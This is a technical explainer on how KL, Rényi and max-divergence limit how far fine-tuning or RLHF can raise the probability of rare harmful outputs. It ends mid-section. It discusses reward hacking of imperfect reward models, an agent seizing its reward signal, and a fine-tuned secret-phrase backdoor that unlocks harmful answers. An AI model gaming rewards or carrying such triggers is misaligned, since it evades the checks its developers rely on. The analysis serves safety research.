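# Rényi and max-divergence as limits on how much a model update can raise the probability of harmful outputs

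## How a divergence limits the probability of an event

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can change these probabilities after the main training by training the model further on selected examples or for a reward (fine-tuning), removing the influence of part of its training data (unlearning), or altering the rule by which it picks each next word. Such an update can leave almost every answer about as likely as before and still make a rare, harmful answer far more likely. A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Some divergences firmly limit how much probability an answer or a whole class of answers can gain in an update, while others barely limit it.

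Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in a million samples. Its developer updates it and reports a divergence of 1 between the new model and the old. If this is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers commonly use as a penalty when they fine-tune on a reward, the new model could give the harmful answer in up to about one sample in ten. If it is a max-divergence, the new model could give that answer in at most about three samples in a million. Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable "order", can give limits between these two.

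### Four measures on three outputs

Q(x) is the probability that the base model, the model before the update, gives output x, and P(x) is the same probability under the updated model. An event E is a set of outputs, such as all answers that would count as harmful, and P(E) is the sum of P(x) over the outputs in E. The density ratio of an output is P(x)/Q(x). The base model is the reference model here, the one a guarantee compares the updated model to. In other guarantees, the reference is a retrained or separately trained model.

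Imagine a prompt with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Base model Q | Updated model P | Density ratio P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Harmless answer | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the updated model's outputs:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

For the table, this comes to −0.094 + 0.077 + 0.080 = 0.063 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The harmful answer has become five times as likely, but it adds only 0.080 to the total because the updated model still gives it in one sample out of twenty. The slight decline in refusals contributes −0.094, which more than cancels that increase.

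Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, averages a power of the density ratio over the base model's outputs and takes the logarithm afterwards:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^α

At order 2, the sum is 0.711 + 0.250 + 0.250, and the divergence is 0.19 nats. At order 10, the harmful answer's term includes a factor of 5^10, nearly ten million, which makes it far larger than the other two terms, and the divergence is 1.28 nats. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, here ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

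In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and max-divergence is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. A limit at a high order is therefore stronger than the same limit at a low order.

### The bound from max-divergence

Let the max-divergence of the updated model from the base model be at most ε. By definition, every single output then satisfies P(x) ≤ e^ε Q(x). Add up these inequalities over all outputs in E. The left side becomes P(E), the right side becomes e^ε times Q(E), and so

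P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E)

The same limit, a factor of e^ε, applies to every event, however rare, including those nobody thought to test. In the table e^ε is 5, and the probability of the harmful answer rose by exactly that factor. The probability of the larger event "anything except a refusal" rose from 0.10 to 0.20, a factor of 2. An event's ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of the outputs in it, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

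A bound on the max-divergence is hard to obtain because the max-divergence depends only on the output with the largest ratio of updated-model probability to base-model probability. If the updated model can give an output that the base model never gives, the max-divergence is infinite.

### The bound from Rényi divergence

Now let D be the Rényi divergence of some finite order α. D can stay within the limit even when the probability ratio on one output is large, if that output is rare enough, so the argument needs one more step.

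Start by ignoring everything about an answer except whether it lies in E. This turns each model into a two-outcome distribution, with outcomes "E" and "not E". Merging outputs in this way cannot increase a divergence, a fact that van Erven and Harremoës prove in general under the name of data processing. For the present case the reason is short. Within E, the average density ratio, weighted by Q, is P(E)/Q(E). The curve t^α bends upward, so the average of the α-th powers is at least the α-th power of the average. The outputs in E therefore contribute at least P(E)^α Q(E)^(1−α) to the sum inside the logarithm. The same holds outside E, which gives

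P(E)^α Q(E)^(1−α) + (1 − P(E))^α (1 − Q(E))^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

The second term on the left is never negative, so the inequality survives without it. Move the power of Q(E) to the right and take the α-th root:

P(E) ≤ (e^D Q(E))^((α−1)/α)

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) proves the same result in one step with Hölder's inequality. As α grows, the exponent (α−1)/α approaches 1 and the bound approaches the max-divergence bound.

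At any finite order, though, the exponent is below 1, and the bound is no longer a constant multiple of Q(E). Dividing both sides by Q(E) gives the largest permitted multiple, e^(D(α−1)/α) × Q(E)^(−1/α), which grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If the event is a hundred times rarer, this multiple is ten times larger at order 2 but only about 1.6 times larger at order 10.

Mironov gives an example with a Rényi divergence of order 10 and 0.1 nats. Under this limit, a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586, 0.001 to 0.00218, and 10⁻⁶ to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶. A max-divergence of 0.1 nats would limit all three increases to about 10.5 per cent. He calls the Rényi guarantee "more onerous in application" because judging the new risk requires first estimating the old one. This is difficult for harmful outputs, since the rarer an output is, the harder it is to estimate its base rate.

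The formula also loses some precision when the divergence is very small. If D is 0, the two models are identical, yet at order 10 the formula's limit for a one-in-a-million event is still four in a million. Mironov lists this among his open questions. For a single event, this can be fixed by keeping the "not E" term and solving the two-term inequality numerically. At D = 0 this gives P(E) = Q(E), and at D = 0.001 it limits the same event to 2.5 in a million, compared with 4 in a million from the short formula.

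### One in a million, with a budget of one nat

KL divergence needs separate treatment. As α falls toward 1 the exponent (α−1)/α falls to 0, and the Rényi formula shrinks to the empty statement that P(E) is at most 1. Data processing still applies to KL divergence, however, and the reduction to two outcomes gives

P(E) ln(P(E)/Q(E)) + (1 − P(E)) ln((1 − P(E))/(1 − Q(E))) ≤ D

With Q(E) = 10⁻⁶ and D = 1, the largest P(E) that satisfies this is 9.5 per cent. The table below compares that figure with the other bounds, each with a budget of one nat.

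| Probability under the base model | KL divergence | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22% | 5.2% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 0.16% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 0.0052% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the KL column, an event a million times rarer has a ceiling only about four times lower. A looser form of the inequality shows why: P(E) is at most (D + ln 2)/ln(1/Q(E)). Making E a million times rarer under Q adds only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the denominator.

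The 9.5 per cent limit is tight, because an actual distribution reaches it. That distribution is the base model with the probability of every harmful output multiplied by about 95,000 and that of every other output multiplied by 0.905, which keeps the total at 1. The harmful outputs add 0.095 × ln 95,000, or 1.09 nats, to the KL divergence, and the others subtract 0.09. The new model is therefore only one nat from the base model in KL divergence, but it gives a harmful answer in about one sample in ten and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its Rényi divergence from the base model is much larger, at 9.1 nats for order 2 and 11.2 for order 10, and its max-divergence is 11.5 nats.

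An example from van Erven and Harremoës helps explain the gap between KL divergence and max-divergence. If the updated model produces only outputs in E, in their old proportions, its divergence from the base model is −ln Q(E) at every order, including KL. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 13.8 nats. The measures differ when the model is harmful only some of the time. KL divergence is an average over the updated model's samples, so if a tenth of them are harmful, it falls to roughly a tenth of 13.8, less a correction for the randomness of the mixture. Max-divergence falls only by ln 10, to about 11.5.

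Real distributions can also come close to the Rényi figures in the table. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) build a distribution of the same shape, which scales up the probability of every outcome in the event by the same factor and scales down everything else. At order 2 and a divergence of one nat, their construction raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.13 per cent, compared with the bound of 0.16 per cent.

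A KL constraint guarantees that an unlikely event stays unlikely only if the budget is small enough, and the budget must shrink with the event's probability under the base policy. Supporters of KL penalties sometimes leave out this condition. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write that a KL constraint ensures that very bad outcomes stay very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. With a budget of one nat, this is false for the distribution just described. To hold a one-in-a-million event to ten in a million, the KL limit must be about 0.000014 nats. To match the 2.7 in a million that a max-divergence of one nat secures, it must be about one millionth of a nat. Ordinary fine-tuning can hardly stay within such limits.

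Cohen and colleagues' comparison of KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is better supported. A limit of 0.1 on total variation lets any event gain ten percentage points, even one the base model never produced. KL divergence at least grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Converting a KL limit into a total variation limit loses this advantage. Pinsker's inequality, the usual way to convert, turns one nat into a possible gain of 71 percentage points, while the two-outcome calculation gives 9.5. Bai, Langlois and colleagues therefore find, in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, that Pinsker's inequality is useful for unlikely events only when the KL divergence is very small.

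### Choosing the order

When the Rényi divergence is known at several orders, each order gives a valid bound, and the smallest bound is the tightest. The best order is often intermediate, because lowering α tightens the bound by reducing D but loosens it by reducing the exponent.

For example, Mironov computes the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ as α times μ²/(2σ²), where μ is the distance between their centres. If the centres are √2 standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is one nat, the divergence at order α is α nats, and the max-divergence is infinite because the probability ratio grows without limit in the tail. For an event with probability 10⁻⁶ under the first distribution, the KL bound alone limits the probability under the second to 9.5 per cent. The limit is 0.27 per cent at order 2 and 3.2 per cent at order 10, and it is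 lowest at an order of about 3.7, where it is 0.062 per cent. The highest probability that such an event can reach is 0.042 per cent, when it lies in the tail on the side toward the second centre, so the optimized bound is about 50 per cent too high.

Two pairs of distributions can thus have the same KL divergence of one nat while one allows the event a probability of 9.5 per cent and the other 0.042 per cent. The curve of Rényi divergences across orders can distinguish the two pairs, even where max-divergence is infinite and so sets no limit. This matters for methods that add normal noise during training.

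### Direction and reference

All the inequalities so far use the divergence of the updated model P from the base model Q, and they limit how much an event's probability can rise. The divergence of Q from P limits how much it can fall. The two divergences can differ widely. In the three-output example, the max-divergence of P from Q is 1.61 nats, while that of Q from P is only 0.12, because no output lost more than about 11 per cent of its probability. Keeping both divergences small also limits how much an update can make a model safer. If the base model gives a harmful answer in 10 per cent of samples and the max-divergence is at most one nat in each direction, the updated model must still give that answer in at least 3.7 per cent.

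A limit relative to the base model also lets the updated model keep any fault the base model has. If the updated model and a model that people trust both have a small KL divergence from the base model, that does not guarantee a small divergence of the updated model from the trusted one. Cohen and colleagues give a two-outcome example in which the trusted model never takes a certain action, the base model takes it with a tiny probability, and the updated model equals the base model. The KL divergence from the base model is then 0 for the updated model and tiny for the trusted model, but the updated model's divergence from the trusted model is infinite.

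Max-divergence bounds can be chained if they run in the same direction. If no output is more than e^a times as likely under the updated model as under the base model, and none is more than e^b times as likely under the base model as under the trusted model, then none is more than e^(a+b) times as likely under the updated model as under the trusted model. Mironov proves a mixed version that combines a Rényi divergence from the updated model to the base model with a max-divergence from the base model to the trusted model. The chain fails in the example of Cohen and colleagues because the max-divergence from the base model to the trusted model is infinite. The small divergence in that example runs from the trusted model to the base model, and training a model to imitate a trusted source typically ensures a small divergence only in that direction.

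### Why the bound must hold for each prompt

A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so the calculations above apply to one prompt at a time. Training penalties are usually averages. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), for instance, defines the KL penalty in fine-tuning from human feedback as an expectation over the situations the updated policy reaches.

A KL divergence averaged over prompts can be small even if the update greatly changes the answers to a rare prompt. For example, an update might leave the answers to 999 of 1,000 equally frequent prompts unchanged and shift the answers to the last one by 10 nats. The average is then only 0.01 nats, but on that one prompt the probability of a harmful answer could rise from one in a million to as much as 76 per cent. The prompt may also become more common in use, because a person who wants the harmful answer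 will choose a prompt that produces it.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their theoretical work by defining the KL constraint as a maximum over everything the agent might observe, so the two policies stay close in every case. For a chat model, the observations are the user's text.

Averaging over prompts can hide a large divergence on a rare prompt, and raising the order reduces this problem without removing it. If the order-2 divergence over prompts and answers together is one nat, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of the traffic can still have a divergence of 7.4 nats, provided the answers to all other prompts keep the same probabilities. Only max-divergence avoids the problem. The probability of the prompt cancels from the ratio, so the largest ratio over all pairs of prompt and answer is also an upper limit on the ratio for any prompt that can occur. However, a maximum measured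 on a list of test prompts covers only those prompts.

Sampling can also miss rare events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that B samples from the base model all miss an event of probability μ with probability (1 − μ)^B, which is 99.9 per cent for a one-in-a-million event and a thousand samples.

### Where the inequality comes from

Alfréd Rényi published his family of divergences in 1961. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), he derived it from what he called "intuitively evident postulates". The family's properties remained scattered through the literature until van Erven and Harremoës collected them in a reference paper.

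Researchers in several fields have used the event bound, often with little contact between them. Mansour and colleagues, in work first presented in 2009, studied how badly a predictor might do on data unlike its training data. Their lemma limits the predictor's average loss under the new distribution in terms of a power of its average loss under the old one. If the loss is 1 on harmful outputs and 0 on all others, the lemma is exactly the event bound.

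Cryptographers call the inequality "probability preservation". Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev brought Rényi divergence into lattice-based cryptography, which rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Langlois, Stehlé and Steinfeld stated the general inequality in 2014. In this setting, the event is a successful attack, such as a forged signature. The proofs use the inequality in reverse to show that an attack that works with noticeable probability against the real scheme must also work, with a somewhat smaller probability, against an idealized one. Bai and colleagues explain the advantage over older proofs based on statistical distance, another name for total variation. Those proofs need the distance to be smaller than the attacker's chance of success, which may itself be very small, whereas a moderate Rényi divergence can still give a useful result.

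A third line of work came from the study of rare events in engineering and finance. Atar and Merhav (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound*, used the inequality to estimate error rates of communication channels and noted that it holds with equality when one distribution is the other conditioned on the event. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied how wrong an estimate of a rare event's probability can be if the underlying model is slightly wrong. They optimized the bound over the order, in both directions. They also showed that the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard statistical tool, does not help because its limit on the relative change grows as one over the square root of the event's probability, which is a factor of a thousand for a one-in-a-million event.

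The connection to training data came through differential privacy, a standard for computations on personal records. Under its strictest form, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, which is a limit on max-divergence. Mironov replaced max-divergence with a Rényi divergence of finite order, mainly because normally distributed noise can never meet the strict form and because Rényi limits add up when someone runs several computations on the same data. His distributions describe the results of a randomized computation, not the answers sampled from one finished model. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) develops his definition in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

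## Fine-tuning on a reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

KL divergence most often enters a language model's training as a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a score. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. The reward model makes errors, especially on answers unlike those it learned from, so the developer adds a penalty to keep the language model near the base model, where the scores are more reliable. For a single prompt, training seeks the distribution P that maximizes

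J(P) = Σ P(x) r(x) − β D_KL(P‖Q)

Here r(x) is the reward of output x, and β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence from the base model. At β = 0.1, another nat of divergence increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

### The exact optimum limits every density ratio

The best P has a simple form. Multiply each base probability by e^(r(x)/β), then divide by the total, Z = Σ Q(x) e^(r(x)/β), so that the results add up to 1:

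P*(x) = Q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β ln(P*(x)/Q(x)) + β ln Z, and put that into J. The terms in Q cancel, leaving

J(P) = β ln Z − β D_KL(P‖P*)

Only the last term depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so J is highest when P equals P*. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* for a class of penalties that includes KL, assuming the base model gives every possible answer some probability. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, so only differences between rewards matter.

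Suppose that the rewards for a prompt span a range R from lowest to highest. Z is an average of e^(r/β) over the base model's outputs, so it lies between the smallest and the largest value of e^(r/β). The density ratio e^(r(x)/β)/Z must then satisfy

e^(−R/β) ≤ P*(x)/Q(x) ≤ e^(R/β)

The exact optimum therefore has a max-divergence of at most R/β from the base model, and the same limit holds in the other direction, even though the developer penalized only KL divergence.

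The limit can still allow a very large increase. Wu and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1, so R = 1. With β = 0.1 the largest permitted factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so a harmful answer that the base model gives once in a million samples could rise to 2.2 per cent of samples. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1 and everything else at 0, the harmful answer's probability rises to 2.16 per cent, at a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats. The largest permitted factor is very sensitive to β. It is 2.7 at β = 1 and e^100 at β = 0.01, and limiting it to ten requires a β of at least 0.43.

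The bound is tighter for answers the reward model rates poorly. Because the curve e^(r/β) bends upward, Z is at least e^(m/β), where m is the base model's average reward, and the density ratio of x is at most e^((r(x) − m)/β). At the exact optimum, any answer with a below-average reward therefore loses probability, and a harmful answer becomes more likely only if the reward model scores it above the base model's average. If that average is 0.5, even an answer with the top score becomes at most 148 times as likely.

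### Why a trained model does not inherit the limit

Training only approximates P*, because the developer samples answers, adjusts the parameters in small steps and stops at some point. Some developers also change β during training to keep the measured KL near a target.

The second formula for J implies that a trained model can come close to the maximum and still make a rare event far more likely than it is under P*. If the model's J falls short of the maximum by Δ, its KL divergence from P* is exactly Δ/β. A shortfall of 0.01, one per cent of the reward range, gives a divergence of 0.1 nats when β = 0.1. By the two-outcome inequality for KL, an event with a probability of one in a million under P* can then have a probability of up to 1.2 per cent under the trained model. Because training averages J over prompts, the shortfall on a rare prompt can also be much larger than the average.

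Errors in the reward model make this worse. Wu and colleagues describe how a reward model trained on sparse data must extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and how the language model then becomes more likely to give the answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the base model produces n independent answers and the developer returns the one with the highest reward. An answer x can be returned only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most nQ(x). The density ratio is therefore at most n for every output, and P(E) ≤ nQ(E) for every event E, however wrong the reward model is. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million answer that the reward model rates above all others is returned just under 100 times in a million.

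Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the corresponding limit on the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) × ln(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1))

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.9 nats at order 2 and 4.35 at order 10. It approaches the KL divergence, 3.6 nats, as the order falls to 1, and the max-divergence, ln 100 or 4.6 nats, as the order grows without limit. These values are close together, whereas an update with a KL divergence of one nat can have a max-divergence above eleven.

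This guarantee requires n times the computation for each answer, so a factor of 22,000 would take 22,000 draws. A developer could avoid the extra computation by training a model to imitate the selected answers, but an imperfect imitation would lose the guarantee for the same reason that RLHF training lacks it.

### Rewards without a ceiling

The factor e^(R/β) gives no bound if the rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Z is then infinite at every β, so the optimum P* doesn't exist. The paper's main theorem is that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution under the base model, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

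The construction moves a little probability to the extreme tail of the reward distribution. Suppose the base model gives a reward above t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1, so that its average reward is 2. For any one large t, raising that probability to 10/t adds about 20 to the average reward. At t = 1,000, this turns a one-in-a-million event into a one-in-a-hundred event, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, with probability e^(−t), the same change produces a divergence close to 10 nats however large t is.

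A further theorem extends the result to language models, which build an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and receive a reward for the finished text. Suppose the reward is the answer's true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the usefulness is not, some models with almost no KL divergence from the base model have enormous rewards but are no more useful than the base model. If both are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the usefulness has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true usefulness without limit. According to the paper, the independence assumption probably fails in practice. The theorem shows only that the bad models exist, so the paper doesn't establish whether training would find them.

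To test whether current reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens and 16,000 shorter texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Scores from a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normally distributed on the random strings. Scores from the larger Starling 7B also looked roughly normal on the generated texts but were ambiguous on the random strings. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high Starling scores. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Using it in one per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

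This is reassuring about that one string. But all the strings that a reward model wrongly scores highly may together be far more probable under the base model than any single one, and exploiting the whole set would then incur a far smaller penalty.

A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum. That alone doesn't help, because with R = 1,000 and β = 0.1, an output's probability can still rise by a factor of up to e^10,000. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, deliberately capping the reward prevents the failure, but only if the developer caps the reward of each answer rather than the average reward.

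### Penalizing a higher order

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL limit with a Rényi limit of order α, which must hold for every prompt. The optimal density ratio is then proportional to

max(r(x) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where t is a threshold that makes the divergence exactly equal to the permitted budget. (If the budget is large enough, all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward.) The form follows from weighing gain against cost. The cost of raising a density ratio w a little further grows like ln w under KL, so the best ratio grows exponentially with the reward. Under a Rényi limit the cost grows like w^(α−1), and the best ratio is only a power of the reward. At order 2, an answer whose reward exceeds t by 1,000 gets a ratio 1,000 times that of an answer that exceeds it by 1. At order 11 it gets only twice the ratio.

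Extremely high rewards have limited influence mainly because the power law grows slowly, although Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the truncation. The truncation removes every answer with a reward below t, so the optimal model never refuses if refusals score below t.

Their guarantee assumes that rewards are "sub-Weibull": the probability that a reward lies more than s from the base model's average is at most 2 exp(−(s/K)^θ) for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, and a θ below 1 allows genuinely heavy ones. If D is the Rényi divergence from the base model, the average reward can then rise by at most

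C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends on α and θ. Under KL no such limit exists for a heavy-tailed reward. The constants are large, though. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, the formula allows a rise of at least 8.9C even at D = 0, where the two models are identical and the true rise is zero. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as proof that the rise is finite.

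The tail of 1/t² in the earlier example is too heavy to be sub-Weibull for any θ. Hölder's inequality, which also yields the event bound, can still cover it at a suitable order:

average of r under P ≤ e^(D(α−1)/α) × (average of |r|^(α/(α−1)) under Q)^((α−1)/α)

If the Rényi divergence of order 3 is limited to one nat, the average reward can rise from 2 to at most 4.9. At order 2, the inequality gives no limit because the average of r² is infinite. The order needed for a finite limit therefore depends on how heavy the reward's tail is.

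A harmful answer may earn an ordinary reward, so its probability could multiply without moving the average reward much. Limiting the average reward therefore doesn't limit harm, and protection has to come from the Rényi constraint. If the trained model satisfies that constraint on a prompt, the event bound applies, but as with KL, a penalty during training doesn't establish that the model satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on token strings that attack the reward model. They report that higher Rényi orders reduced the inflation of extreme rewards, and that the learned reward agreed better with a more trusted one than under KL.

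A related penalty adds a chi-squared term, the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, to the KL divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, Wu and colleagues' general formula gives a largest possible density ratio of about 5.2 at the exact optimum, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the stronger penalty, which also results in less reward at the same β.

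### A base model that imitates people

A stricter divergence doesn't help if the base model already gives too much probability to the wrong behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a base model that is an ideal Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's actions. It considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on the actions it has seen. It can't rule out that the person would behave quite differently after something unprecedented happens, because it has no data on such cases.

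They then consider an agent that starts from this base model and seeks high reward. For any unprecedented event and any reward level below the best attainable, they show that some policy reaches that level once the event has happened, with a bounded KL divergence from the base model. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the agent's lifetime. It depends on the combined length of a few short programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognizes the event, one that computes a number tied to the reward level and the history, and a small fixed amount of code.

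For each hypothesis in the predictor's mixture, the proof adds a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and pursues reward afterwards. If the variant's program is k bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of at most 2^k. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio. The reward-seeking policy therefore has at least 2^(−k) of the weight in the base model's predictions after the event.

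This argument bounds the ratio for every sequence of actions, so a max-divergence budget of the same size would also allow the policy. If k is 100, the budget is about 69 nats for all of the agent's remaining actions. That would be a very loose limit for one chat answer, but over a million actions it averages less than 0.0001 nats per action.

The result supports a warning about safety only if near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that both are plausible for advanced agents. More training data for the base model helps very little, because the description length of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

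Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether the argument carries over by fine-tuning a model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base model. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the tuned model readily exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They would prefer a base model that asks for human help when it is uncertain, but the version with formal guarantees requires too much computation.

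### KL and harm rates in 2026 experiments

In fine-tuning experiments, safety can collapse quickly, and a strong KL penalty can prevent much of the loss. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five chat models to copy given answers, a simpler setting than RLHF. Their loss combines a copying term with a KL term that penalizes departure from the original, aligned model, and the two weights add up to 1. A safety critic raises the KL weight from 0.1 toward 0.9 when a training batch looks risky. The critic is either a classifier on the model's internal activations or a second language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 300 harmful requests, after training on harmful examples and after training on grade-school mathematics.

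| Model | Before | Harmful data, no penalty | Harmful data, adaptive penalty | Mathematics, no penalty | Mathematics, adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 13.3 |

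With the adaptive penalty, three of the five models ended up more harmful after training on mathematics than after training on harmful examples, probably because the critic rated the mathematics as safe and so kept the KL weight low. On purely harmful data, adapting the KL weight had little benefit over fixing it at a high value. In a separate test, a fixed KL weight of 0.9 gave harm rates of 9.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as the adaptive method. A fixed KL weight of 0.1 gave harm rates above 89 per cent.

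The direction of the penalty may explain these numbers. Goel and colleagues define it as the divergence of the tuned model from the aligned one, but their formula computes the divergence of the aligned model from the tuned one. With that formula and weights that add up to 1, the exact optimum at each token is a mixture of the aligned model and the training data, in which the aligned model's share equals the KL weight. At a weight of 0.9 the model would follow the harmful example about a tenth of the time, and at 0.1 about nine tenths of the time, which is roughly what the experiment found. Two models are too few to confirm this account. If it is right, a penalty with a weight of 0.9 stops any answer from losing more than a tenth of its probability but does not limit the factor by which a rare harmful answer's probability can increase.

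Another of their experiments shows that a change can go largely unseen outside particular prompts. They trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase appeared. Without a penalty, Llama-3.2-3B then gave harmful answers to 2.7 per cent of requests without the phrase and 94.7 per cent of requests with it. The adaptive penalty cut the rate for requests with the phrase to 7.0 per cent. However, the penalty acted on the phrase directly because half the training examples contained it, and it could not do the same for a trigger missing from the data.

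In another study, researchers tracked KL divergence without penalizing it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, ranked harmless training examples by how far each would push a model's internal activations toward compliance. They then fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. On HEx-PHI, the harm rates were:

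| Model | Before | Highest-ranked examples | Lowest-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 5.9% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.9% | 65.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 83.0% | 8.3% |

The researchers also compared the tuned models with the aligned originals, token by token, on the benchmark's harmful requests. The KL divergence stayed minimal after training on the lowest-ranked examples, but the highest-ranked examples caused large shifts, concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer, where a model typically starts either to refuse or to comply. They give no figures, but the harm rates imply a lower bound on the divergence. If the benchmark answers were sampled from the models' full distributions, a rise in the harm rate from 5.9 to 91.0 per cent requires an average KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats over the test prompts. The same calculation gives at least 2.7 nats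 for Llama-3.2-3B after unpenalized training on harmful data.

These results reasonably support using KL as a practical control. A model that refuses most harmful requests can't start answering most of them without a large KL divergence on those requests, so a developer who measures KL on them will notice. If a model answers certain requests harmfully 5 per cent of the time, limiting the average KL on those requests to 0.1 nats would keep the rate below about 17 per cent. But the same limit would let a one-in-a-million answer become about 12,000 times as likely.

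## Rejecting outputs whose probability has grown too much

A developer can enforce a limit when the model answers, whereas a penalty during training only encourages the model to stay near its reference model. The developer draws an answer, computes its probability under the deployed model and under the reference model by multiplying its token probabilities, and discards it if the ratio of the first to the second is too large. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed this method in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. Their guarantee is the max-divergence bound, so the method also applies to harmful answers if a suitable reference model exists.

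### Near access-freeness

In US law, a person who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues turn access into a comparison between models. They assign to each protected work C a safe model Q_C, trained without C. A model P is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C, no output is more than 2^k times as likely under P as under Q_C. The constant k is a max-divergence in bits, where one bit is a factor of 2, or about 0.69 nats. For every event E,

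P(E|x) ≤ 2^k × Q_C(E|x)

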